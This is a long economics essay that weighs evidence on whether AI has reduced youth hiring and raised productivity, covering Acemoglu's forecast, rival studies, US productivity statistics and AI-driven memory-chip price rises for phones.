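Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had reduced hiring or increased separations, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Its economists compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. For workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate fell from 3.2 to 3.0 percent in jobs that AI could more easily take over. It fell further in jobs with low exposure, from 4.0 to 3.3 percent, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were the main cause.

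The economic research institute ifo compared 140 occupations in Germany. In those most exposed to AI, the number of full-time workers aged 20 to 24 fell by 14 percent after the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000 (Reuters, 2026, *Ifo*). Total employment grew by 1.8 percent in those occupations but fell by 6.4 percent in the least exposed ones.

The French evidence is closer to the American. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, permanent hires at ages 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. This difference of 20.8 points shrinks to 3.8 after age 50. Hires on all contracts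 fell by 22 percent in the exposed occupations and rose by 1 percent in the others, so employers weren't simply switching to temporary contracts.

Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, found no disproportionate effect on young workers across the 27 member states. According to Infobae (2026), the rate at which people aged 15 to 29 started new jobs fell from 17.9 percent in 2022 to 15.9 percent in 2025. For people aged 30 to 49, it fell from 10.2 to 8.9 percent, a slightly larger proportional drop. The slowdown was also similar for the two age groups in the occupations that use AI most.

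| Study | Data | Ages | Ranking of jobs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | 22–25 | tasks a model could speed up | employment 19 percent short of less exposed peers |
| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey, summer 2026 | graduates, 22–25 | mostly none; graduates against other groups | no significant rise in relative unemployment |
| Statistics Canada | labour force survey to August 2026 | 15–29 | exposure, and whether AI assists or replaces | smaller fall in hiring in vulnerable jobs |
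| ifo Institute | German employment agency records | 20–24 | tasks a model could do twice as fast | full-time employment down 14 percent in most exposed jobs |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | French hiring records to March 2026 | 21–29 | skills a model could perform alone | permanent hires down 28 percent, against 8 percent |
| Eurofound | 27 EU countries to 2025 | 15–29 | actual use of AI | similar slowdown for young and older workers |

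### Why the results differ

The two American studies may both be right, though they appear to conflict. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 2 percent in the payroll data, despite the 19 percent gap. If graduates who can't find an exposed job take another one or stay in education, unemployment barely changes. Fairlie and Wu's result is therefore good evidence against the wave of graduate unemployment that executives such as Larry Fink of BlackRock feared for that summer, but weak evidence against a change in which jobs young people get. Their comparison of 2026 with the previous four summers would also understate the increase in graduate unemployment if AI had already raised it by 2024.

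The German and French figures need some care before anyone sets them beside the 19 percent. The ifo Institute's 14 percent is a plain fall, so its American counterpart is the 11 percent. To get a relative gap, one has to know what happened to young people in less exposed jobs. If their employment fell by 6.4 percent, as it did for all ages in the least exposed occupations, the German shortfall would be

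1 − (239 ÷ 279) ÷ 0.936 ≈ 8 percent

which is less than half the American figure. (That assumption may be wrong, since Germany has had fewer young people entering work and more of them studying for longer.)

The French figure counts hires, which can fall steeply while employment hardly changes. In the exposed occupations, the number of permanent contracts ending among workers aged 21 to 29 also fell, by 23 percent. With 28 percent fewer hires and 23 percent fewer departures, an employer that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would hire 72 and lose 77, a net loss of only five employees. A young person looking for a first job would still find 28 percent fewer openings.

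Wide age bands hide an effect that is concentrated in a few years of age. In the American data, the most exposed fifth of occupations lost about 18 points relative to the least exposed at ages 22 to 25, but only about 5 points, within the margin of error, at ages 26 to 30. Statistics Canada and Eurofound put everyone from 15 to 29 into one group, so they would find a much smaller gap even if the American pattern held exactly in their countries.

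Studies also rank occupations by exposure in different ways. The ifo Institute defines exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do at least twice as fast without loss of quality (Hahn, *KI und Arbeitsmarkt*). Bergeaud and colleagues had Claude agents rate 16,740 skills from 0 to 5 by how well the AI of April 2026 could perform them alone, then lowered the rating for work that needs experience or human contact (Clubic, *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA*). With this adjustment, an accounting assistant scores about four times as high as a finance director. The adjustment also makes an effect on young workers more likely to be found, because the jobs it leaves near the top of the ranking are junior ones.

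Eurofound ranks occupations by actual AI use, which combines those where AI does the work with those where it helps people do more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a decline in employment only in the first kind, so an average over both could easily be near zero.

The choice of starting date can reverse a result. Eurofound found that 30.3 percent of newly hired young people entered high-use occupations in 2025, up from 27.7 percent in 2019. The share did not collapse over that period, but it could have peaked in 2022 and fallen since. The Bank of Canada found that after 2019, unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had more trouble finding work than those in less exposed ones, while separations stayed about equal. Statistics Canada, which started in 2022 and measured hires of all kinds, found no such pattern. The Bank of Canada's earlier starting date means its result includes changes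 from before ChatGPT existed.

### The rival explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so higher borrowing costs, rather than AI, could have caused employers to stop hiring around that time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, and the gap between the most and least exposed occupations stayed at 18 points. The most rate-sensitive jobs are in fields like construction, where AI exposure is low. But their measure of sensitivity is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software firms that depended on cheap capital. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept growing after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

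Over-hiring during the pandemic explains some of the decline in programming. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs rose above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, fell to 2.5 percent by 2022 and is now 1.9 percent. Most of that drop happened before ChatGPT could have replaced any programmers. In the American payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain and had occurred by November 2022, and the other 17 or so came afterwards.

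If firms were only returning to normal, the decline should have stopped in late 2022. This argument is strong but incomplete, because a firm that hired too many 23-year-olds in 2021 has too many 28-year-olds in 2026 and may need few beginners until some of them leave. The gap also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms or computer occupations, so software alone cannot explain it.

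Remote work is harder to separate from AI, because language models can often help with jobs that can be done entirely on a laptop. Beginners may also learn less from colleagues they never meet, which makes them less attractive to hire. Controlling for remote work reduces the American gap only from 18 to 15 points, but Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much more when they used online professional profiles and job postings. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was common. The French researchers suggest that the two causes work together, because firms with remote staff had to write their procedures down, and written procedures are easier to automate.

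Education is the rival explanation that most weakens the Canaries result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap falls from 18 to 9 points and is only marginally significant. In their other sample it falls from 19 to 6 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 21 points behind to 9 ahead. That interval is too wide for a precise null, so the result is inconclusive.

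How to interpret this depends on why education matters. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so employers may have lost interest in recent graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. In that case, the smaller estimate is the right one. Alternatively, language models may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education removes part of the effect being measured. The evidence is mixed. Among occupations with few graduates, employment fell in the exposed ones and grew in the least exposed, which suggests an effect of AI. Among those where more than 70 percent of workers have degrees, employment fell with little difference by exposure, which suggests a problem common to graduates. But such a problem should also have raised graduates' unemployment relative to other young people's, and Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise.

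### How to tell AI from its rivals

Timing offers one test. Coding agents and other AI tools improved enormously between mid-2025 and mid-2026, so if AI is the main cause, the gap should have grown faster. It took 32 months to reach 15 percent and grew by another 4 points in the next 11:

15 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.47 points a month, then 4 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.36

The gap has therefore grown no faster as the tools improved, and perhaps a little more slowly. This suggests AI is not the sole cause, but the evidence is weak because firms need time to change their hiring plans, and some may have cut back in 2023 in expectation of what AI would do later.

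Another test is whether experience protects workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat older workers in the same occupations almost as a control group. If AI can replace textbook knowledge but not years of practice, the decline should be confined to beginners, whereas weak demand for an occupation should hurt everyone in it. The protective effect of experience is less clear in French vacancy data than in the payroll data. The credit insurer Coface and a French employment observatory found that vacancies in exposed occupations had fallen behind at every level of experience, by 14 percent for jobs requiring less than a year and 16 percent for those requiring more than four (IT-Online, 2026, *AI and employment*). They found similar overall shortfalls in Germany and Sweden. These figures don't necessarily conflict with those of the Banque de France, since a 29-year-old can have more than four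 years' experience and vacancies measure advertised jobs rather than hires. But they are consistent with either AI beginning to affect experienced staff or a general slump in office work.

The most useful comparison is of employment in the same occupation at firms that adopt AI and similar firms that don't, before and after adoption. Interest rates, graduates' schooling and the pandemic affect both groups. The firms in ADP's data are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare only states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. It also fell furthest in the West and Northeast, which have many technology and finance jobs, so comparing states doesn't separate the effect of AI from a slump in those industries.

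In studies of individual firms, the timing makes it hard to tell whether AI caused the slowdown in hiring young workers. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum studied 285,000 American firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate AI. Junior hiring at adopters slowed sharply from the first quarter of 2023 while senior employment kept growing, according to AI World. Few firms can have replaced junior staff within four months of ChatGPT's launch, so the adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway. In France, nearly 600 of some 6,000 surveyed firms used AI intensively, and their hiring of young people had weakened more than other firms', with no significant difference in total employment. But Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) points out that the survey measured AI use only in early 2026, long after the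 gap had opened.

The Danish study of pay and hours did compare workplaces in this way, but its records end in 2024. A large employer could improve on all of these studies by giving AI agents to a randomly chosen group of its offices a year before the others and counting how many entry-level workers each office hires. Interest rates, the pandemic and any fall in the quality of graduates would then affect both groups of offices alike.

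## US productivity and the forecast of a small gain

If language models let people get more done in an hour, the gain should eventually appear in national output, regardless of who gets the money. National figures also cover people who never use a chatbot, whom the Danish comparison of users and non-users could not fully account for. But these figures also reflect everything else that happens in the economy, which makes the effect of language models hard to isolate.

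Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel Prize in 2024, has made the most explicit forecast of a small gain. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated as a draft in April 2024, he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.66 percent in total over ten years. Total factor productivity is output relative to labour and capital combined.

### Acemoglu's calculation

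Acemoglu relied on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For small improvements, it says that

productivity gain ≈ share of output in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

Suppose an economy produces $100 of goods and services, and $10 of that pays for tasks that become 20 percent cheaper. The same tasks now cost $8, and the freed workers and machines can produce $2 of something else, so output rises by 2 percent. Firms will also rearrange their work to use more of the cheaper tasks. But if they were already using their resources nearly as well as they could, a small rearrangement adds very little, so the theorem leaves out that gain.

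MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the four numbers Acemoglu put into the formula. Tasks that AI could do or help with make up 20 percent of GDP. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those within ten years. Where they do, they save 27 percent of the labour cost, and labour makes up 53.5 percent of the value of these tasks. So:

affected share of output = 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6 percent

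average cost saving = 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 14.4 percent

productivity gain = 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66 percent

None of these inputs measures what language models have done to the economy. The 20 percent comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, which the American study of young workers also used. The 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology that interprets images. The 27 percent is the average of two early experiments, one on professional writing (40 percent) and one on customer support (14 percent).

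The first draft gave 0.71 percent, which is what the formula produces with a labour share of 57 percent. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expected smaller savings from many of the tasks AI takes on later, which will depend on context and have no such measure. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), this brought the draft's forecast below 0.55 percent. Lichtenberg reported in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (2026) that Acemoglu was still using roughly that figure two years later.

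GDP should rise by more than total factor productivity, because firms will also buy computers and software to take advantage of AI. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years. With American GDP at roughly $90,000 a person, a 1.5 percent gain would be about $1,350 a person each year by the end of that period. Few people would notice a gain that small and that gradual, even if it were shared equally. If Acemoglu is right, the AI null hypothesis will probably survive as far as incomes are concerned.

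### Changing the inputs

Philippe Aghion (also a Nobel laureate) and Simon Bunel put their own numbers into the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. The table starts from Acemoglu's inputs and replaces them with theirs, first one at a time and then all together.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66 percent |
| AI can affect 60 percent of GDP, not 20 | 2.0 percent |
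| Using it is profitable for 50 percent of those tasks, not 23 | 1.4 percent |
| It saves 40 percent of labour costs, not 27 | 1.0 percent |
| Labour's share is 57 percent, not 53.5 | 0.71 percent |
| All four changes | 6.8 percent |

No single change to the inputs comes close to producing the tenfold difference. The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate disagreements about each one can produce very different forecasts. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8 percent over ten years is about 0.68 percentage points a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.07. Tyler Cowen, discussing the draft on his blog, thought 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible, and stressed that Acemoglu was forecasting a tenth of that.

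Most other published forecasts lie between the two. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that 40 percent of labour income is exposed to AI, almost twice Acemoglu's share. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists the resulting gain as 1.5 percent by 2035. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) gives the OECD's range as 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year.

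Some critics think Acemoglu's main error is his estimate of how much time AI saves. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compared his forecast with one based on Anthropic's data about how people use Claude. Both forecasts assume that AI can affect work that accounts for 18 to 20 percent of wages, but their estimates of its effect differ by a factor of about 16. Adhikari attributes the difference to how much AI speeds up work. People in the laboratory experiments worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI, while the usage data suggest 9 to 12 times as fast.

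This can't be the whole explanation if one sticks to Acemoglu's formula. Someone who works k times as fast saves 1 − 1/k of the time, so a twelvefold speed-up saves 92 percent. Replacing 27 percent with 92 multiplies his forecast by only 3.4. Even if AI did all the affected tasks for nothing, the gain would be

0.046 × 0.535 ≈ 2.5 percent

over ten years. The rest of the gap must come from somewhere else, and the likeliest place is the 23 percent. Anyone who assumes that firms will use AI for every exposed task, not just a quarter of them, multiplies the forecast by another 4.3, and the two changes together make a factor of about 15.

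The usage data also have a selection problem, since people give Claude the tasks they expect it to be good at. The data don't include the time people spend checking answers after closing the chat.

But Hulten's theorem is reliable only for small improvements, and a twelvefold speed-up is large. When something becomes twelve times cheaper, people usually want a lot more of it. If they kept spending the same share of their budget on the affected tasks, the freed time would be used to do many more of them, and the gain would be about 0.0246 × ln 12, or 6 percent. The gain would be much smaller if the tasks were useful only in fixed proportion to other work. For example, a shop that can write twelve times as many product descriptions has little use for the extra ones if it still sells the same number of products.

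### The tasks the formula leaves out

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* describes four ways AI could raise productivity. AI can take over tasks, help people with the tasks they keep, improve work that machines already do, or create new tasks and products. Acemoglu calculated the first two and gave the last two little or no weight in his estimate. That is a serious omission over a long period, since much of what people bought in 2000 did not exist in 1900, but it matters less over ten years.

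Research could be the most important omission. Making a task cheaper raises output once, but faster research could raise the rate at which everything else gets cheaper. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* lists AI's effect on research as one of three questions that separate low forecasts from high ones, along with how much work AI can automate and how much institutions will slow it down. At the high end, the economist Anton Korinek has published a scenario in which GDP grows by 18 percent a year.

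Korinek now works for Anthropic, and his newer scenarios are less extreme. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible paths to 2030. The table's productivity figures come from the MIT Stone Center, and its other figures come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI by 2030 | Total factor productivity gain | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment |
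|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4 percent | 0.7 percent | 1.6 percent higher | little changed |
| Substantial | 12 percent | 3.1 percent | 8.3 percent higher | 4.6 percent |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 13.4 percent | 32 percent higher | nearly 12 percent |

The modest scenario is almost exactly Acemoglu's forecast, but over six years instead of ten. Economists at a company that sells language models therefore regard a result like his as possible. Their scenarios are not predictions, and the extreme one, if it came true, would refute the null hypothesis however it is interpreted.

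### Should the evidence of 2026 change the inputs?

In an essay this autumn, Acemoglu kept his forecast that in ten years AI would take over about 5 percent of what people do and add about 1.5 percent to GDP, according to Inc. Russia. He admitted that the models had improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he saw few applications that were easy for firms to adopt and also changed how they produce things. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* reports that he called the figure "no more than a guesstimate".

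Acemoglu argues that the studies showing large time savings tested unusual tasks. In a June interview, he argued that the economy has few tasks of the kind researchers like to test, and that AI is still not good enough at hard ones (reported in Turkish in Dünya's *Nobel ödüllü Daron Acemoğlu'ndan yapay zeka uyarısı*). He thinks very large gains would require something close to artificial general intelligence.

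Acemoglu also gives an example of how a small error rate can spoil a tool. He has dictated his writing to the speech-recognition program Dragon since 1997 because of trouble with his hands. A recent version promised 99 percent accuracy, but errors in the remaining 1 percent can change the meaning of a sentence, so he has to reread every email.

The 20 percent figure now looks too low. It reflects what people thought models of GPT-4's generation could do, and the models of 2026 can complete programming tasks and some freelance projects that those models could not. Penn Wharton's 40 percent seems a more reasonable starting point, though physical work will stay mostly out of reach of a language model.

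The 23 percent is harder to judge. Acemoglu first took it from the computer vision study. In this year's essay he defends a similar figure, a quarter, by pointing to how slowly electricity and computers spread. He has kept roughly the same number but changed his reason for it, which suggests that it is more of a hunch than an estimate. It isn't a bad hunch, though, since agents still fail at most freelance projects and only about one worker in five delegates work to AI.

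For the cost saving, the evidence points both ways. METR's trials of programmers went from a slowdown to a modest speed-up, and Danish users in 2024 reported saving about 3 percent of their hours. Some people in 2026 report saving far more. Raising the figure to 40 percent, as Aghion and Bunel did, is generous but defensible. The result is

0.40 × 0.23 × 0.40 × 0.535 ≈ 2.0 percent

over ten years, or 0.2 points a year. That is three times Acemoglu's forecast and still not much. To get an effect that most people would notice in their incomes by 2030, one has to believe that firms will adopt AI much faster than they adopted earlier technologies, or that it will speed up research.

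In a May interview reported by Digital Today, Acemoglu suggested watching AI agents and whether AI applications become easier to use.

### The official figures

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes quarterly figures for labour productivity, which is output per hour worked. Its main series covers nonfarm businesses. The Tribune (2026) reported the newest figures on 5 November, and the average since 1947 comes from the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September.

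| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6 percent |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 percent |
| Since the end of 2019, per year | 2.2 percent |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019, per year | 1.5 percent |
| 1947 to mid-2026, per year | 2.1 percent |

The annual rate in the first row is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted all year. The actual rise between the second and third quarters was about 0.9 percent.

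US productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle. If it had kept growing at the earlier rate, output per hour would now be nearly 5 percent lower. But 2.2 percent is about the average since the Second World War, and growth was unusually slow in the years after the financial crisis. Neither comparison is much evidence for or against an effect from AI.

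The current cycle began three years before ChatGPT came out, so language models can't explain why productivity growth in the cycle's early years beat the old average. A later starting date makes a better case for AI. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten dated the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, and put growth from then until the third quarter of 2025 at 2.7 percent a year. But hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around a chatbot by spring 2023, and measuring from the start of that year includes a recovery from 2022, when productivity fell.

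Productivity growth since then has not tracked the improvement of the models either. It slowed while coding agents went from unreliable to very capable. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised productivity growth rates of 3.2 percent for 2024 and 2.3 percent for 2025. Growth over the latest four quarters was 2.1 percent.

The breakdown by industry gives some support to the idea that AI is raising productivity. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* reported in October 2025 that Goldman Sachs had found the pick-up mostly in technology and in related fields such as scientific research, engineering and consulting. AI's effects are likely to appear first in these fields, but firms there had also spent years investing in cloud computing and older kinds of software, and Goldman thought it premature to credit AI with all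 of the acceleration. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) put trend productivity growth at 2.5 percent in early 2026, the best since the revival of 1997 to 2005, but found early signs of benefit from AI at only a small number of large firms outside technology.

The series also excludes government, non-profit organisations and households, where AI might matter, so it covers only about 76 percent of GDP. If a chatbot helps a teacher in a public school, or helps someone at home with a tax form, the official productivity figure doesn't change.

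### How large an effect would anyone see?

Productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. During 2025 the annual rate for all businesses went from −1.0 percent in the first quarter to 4.5, then 5.2, then 1.6. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* therefore advises caution with any single quarter.

The Bureau also revises its figures as better data come in. It first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8 percent and then cut it to 1.8, as Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* describes. In November it raised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. That revision changed the level of productivity by about as much as AI would in two and a half years under Acemoglu's estimate. His estimated effect of 0.07 points a year is also smaller than the smallest difference the published growth rates can show, because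 the Bureau rounds them to one decimal place.

A rough calculation shows how long it would take to detect each forecast. Suppose growth in a typical year strays from its trend by one percentage point, and that we somehow know what the trend would have been without AI. To get an effect of δ points a year to stand out by two standard errors, we need about

years = (2 ÷ δ)²

| Forecast | Added growth per year | Years needed |
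|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | about 800 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 points | 15 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points | 9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.10 points | 1 |

The one-point figure is illustrative, and the calculation is generous because nobody knows the trend without AI. It also slightly understates the gain in output per hour implied by Acemoglu's forecast, since output per hour should rise by more than total factor productivity when firms also invest. But even at 0.15 points a year, the wait would be nearly 180 years.

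National productivity data can therefore never confirm his forecast directly. They can only rule out much larger effects, and so far they rule out very little. If AI were already adding 2.1 points a year, everything else in the economy would have added nothing over the past four quarters. That is hard to believe, so AI is almost certainly not yet raising productivity at the extreme scenario's average pace. But it could already be adding half a point a year, or nothing. In a medical trial, such a result would be called inconclusive rather than evidence that the effect is close to zero.

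### Computers, dynamos and the J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for decades, yet American productivity growth had been disappointing since the early 1970s. This became known among economists as the productivity paradox. About ten years later growth picked up strongly, and most economists gave computers much of the credit.

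The economic historian Paul David had suggested in 1990 that people should expect such delays. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, he compared computers with electric power. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but at the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only in the 1920s, when manufacturing productivity surged. David estimated that the spread of electric motors could account for about half of that acceleration.

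The slow part was redesigning the factory. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of along the shafts, build on one floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. It rarely made sense to tear down a good steam-powered factory to do this, so the new layout spread mainly as firms built new plants.

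An office that uses a language model to write the same weekly report that nobody reads has adopted a new technology without reorganizing its work, much like the factories that replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the old drive shafts.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory of how this kind of delay distorts productivity statistics, the productivity J-curve that Humlum and Vestergaard invoke for Denmark. The time a firm spends on training and reorganisation is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. Suppose 100 employees produce $100 of goods an hour, and the firm moves five of them to redesigning its processes. Measured output falls to $95 for the same hours, so measured productivity drops 5 percent, even though the redesign has value too. If it works, the firm may later produce $110 an hour with the same 100 people.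 Measured productivity then rises by nearly 16 percent from its low point, which overstates the improvement because the figures never included the earlier investment. The three economists estimated that counting such investments in computers would have put American total factor productivity about 16 percent above the official level by 2017.

The J-curve is a plausible account of what is happening with AI, but flat productivity, like flat pay in Denmark, would be equally consistent with a technology that matters little. David also chose a technology that everyone already knew had succeeded. To count the J-curve as evidence, we would need to see firms make these investments and the early investors then pull ahead of the rest.

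Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the broader case for slow effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing better models from developing useful products, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. Models can improve in months, but a hospital has to test a product, train its staff, decide who is liable for mistakes and persuade a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more consequential uses to spread more slowly, because mistakes there do more harm. They think the process will take decades.

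The jump in the models' abilities in 2026 doesn't refute this, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said that the models would stop improving. Programming fits their argument less well, because programmers changed how they work within about a year, without the rebuilding that factories needed for electric motors. But programmers can test code easily and undo most mistakes, so one would expect programming to present the fewest obstacles. An occupation where mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot will be a better test. Unlike electric motors, agents may also eventually do some of the reorganising themselves.

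Professional forecasters also seem to expect a delay. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, compared with about 2.0 percent in ordinary medium-term forecasts. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the average economist gave a 61 percent chance to a scenario in which AI does tasks on its own that now take skilled people days. Half a percentage point of extra growth is modest for that scenario, though it is several times what Acemoglu predicts.

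If these people are right, Newport could win on timing.

### Hours saved and work produced

Workers report savings that are far too large to fit comfortably with Acemoglu's forecast. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, the 9 percent who said they saved at least eight hours a week are enough to bring the average for all workers to 0.72 hours, or 1.8 percent of a 40-hour week. Multiplying by labour's share gives

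0.018 × 0.535 ≈ 1.0 percent

If all the hours people say they save turned into extra output, the gain from AI would already exceed Acemoglu's forecast for the whole decade. Either his forecast is too low, people overestimate the time they save, or they use some of that time for something other than producing more.

A survey of 6,000 people who work mainly on computers points to the last two. Newport reports in *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken* that respondents claimed to save 11 hours a week on average, but only 13 percent saw any improvement in their company's performance. Rebecca Hinds, who heads the Work AI Institute, offered several reasons: people don't count the time they spend waiting for agents, many put the same question to several tools in search of a better answer (60 percent said they did), and some use AI to look busy.

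Eleven hours is more than a quarter of the working week. A firm whose staff really saved that much time could do the same work with a quarter fewer people, and its managers would notice. The 13 percent figure is somewhat doubtful too, because it comes from employees, most of whom have no good way to tell whether AI has improved their company's results. Competing firms may also all become more productive at once and pass the gain to customers through lower prices, in which case their employees would see no improvement.

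Records of computer use avoid some of the problems with memory. In *Why Hasn’t AI Made Work Easier?*, Newport describes an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, a company that sells software for monitoring employees. The analysis followed AI users for 180 days before and after they started using AI. Their time on email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their use of business software such as accounting tools rose 94 percent. Time in focused, uninterrupted work fell 9 percent for AI users and hardly changed for people who did not use AI.

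Newport took this as a sign that AI may repeat the history of email, which made each message easier to send and left people with far more messages. He may well be right, but time spent in an application doesn't measure output. Someone who finishes the hard part of a report in half the time will also spend less time on focused work. People may also start using AI when their jobs get busier, in which case the extra messages would have come anyway.

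A software developer commented on Newport's post that tasks which used to take a week now took an hour. The developer could have worked less for the same output, but still worked roughly the same hours because the employer expected it. Such a saving is real, but it won't appear in productivity figures unless the employer finds out about it.

In research, as in programming, speeding up one stage can move the bottleneck to the next. AI may make it easier to come up with ideas, but scientists still have to test them.

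The limit this puts on progress is easy to calculate. If AI makes a share f of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

Suppose that reading, thinking and writing take up 40 percent of the time on a project, and experiments take up the rest. If AI does the reading, thinking and writing ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project would go less than 1.7 times as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before.

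This weakens the argument that AI will speed up research so much that Acemoglu's formula stops mattering, at least in sciences that depend on laboratories. Mathematics has no such bottleneck when a computer can check the proof. A longer list of hypotheses still helps, because scientists can test the most promising ones first. But a drug candidate needs years of trials, and one proposed in 2026 is unlikely to reach most patients before Newport's window closes.

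## Effects on people who do not use AI

People who have never used a chatbot still buy phones, pay for electricity and have personal details on computers that criminals can break into, and AI now affects all three. These effects could reach far more people than the changes in programming or entry-level hiring, and some would occur even if language models were poor tools.

### Memory chips and the price of a phone

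Phones use DRAM memory chips to hold whatever they are working on and NAND flash chips to store apps and photographs. AI data centres need huge amounts of both. Memory makers earn more by selling to data centres, so they have moved factory capacity to chips for AI, which leaves fewer for phones and PCs, at higher prices. According to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), AI orders and multi-year contracts tie up about half of the industry's available capacity. In the second quarter of 2026, DRAM prices rose 47 percent and NAND prices rose 63 percent.

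The table shows the forecast that IDC, a market research firm, published on 2 December. The 2025 figures for phone prices and PCs are worked back from IDC's percentages.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion (−14 percent) | 953 million (−12.6 percent) |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 (+28.7 percent) | $682 (+16.5 percent) |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million (−13.9 percent) | 227 million (−11.2 percent) |

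The 2026 column should be nearly right, because the year is almost over. IDC has a poor record when forecasting further ahead. In February it expected phone prices to rise 14 percent in 2026, according to *Smartphone market set for biggest-ever decline in 2026 on memory price surge* (The Straits Times, 2026). By August it had roughly doubled that forecast, in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026).

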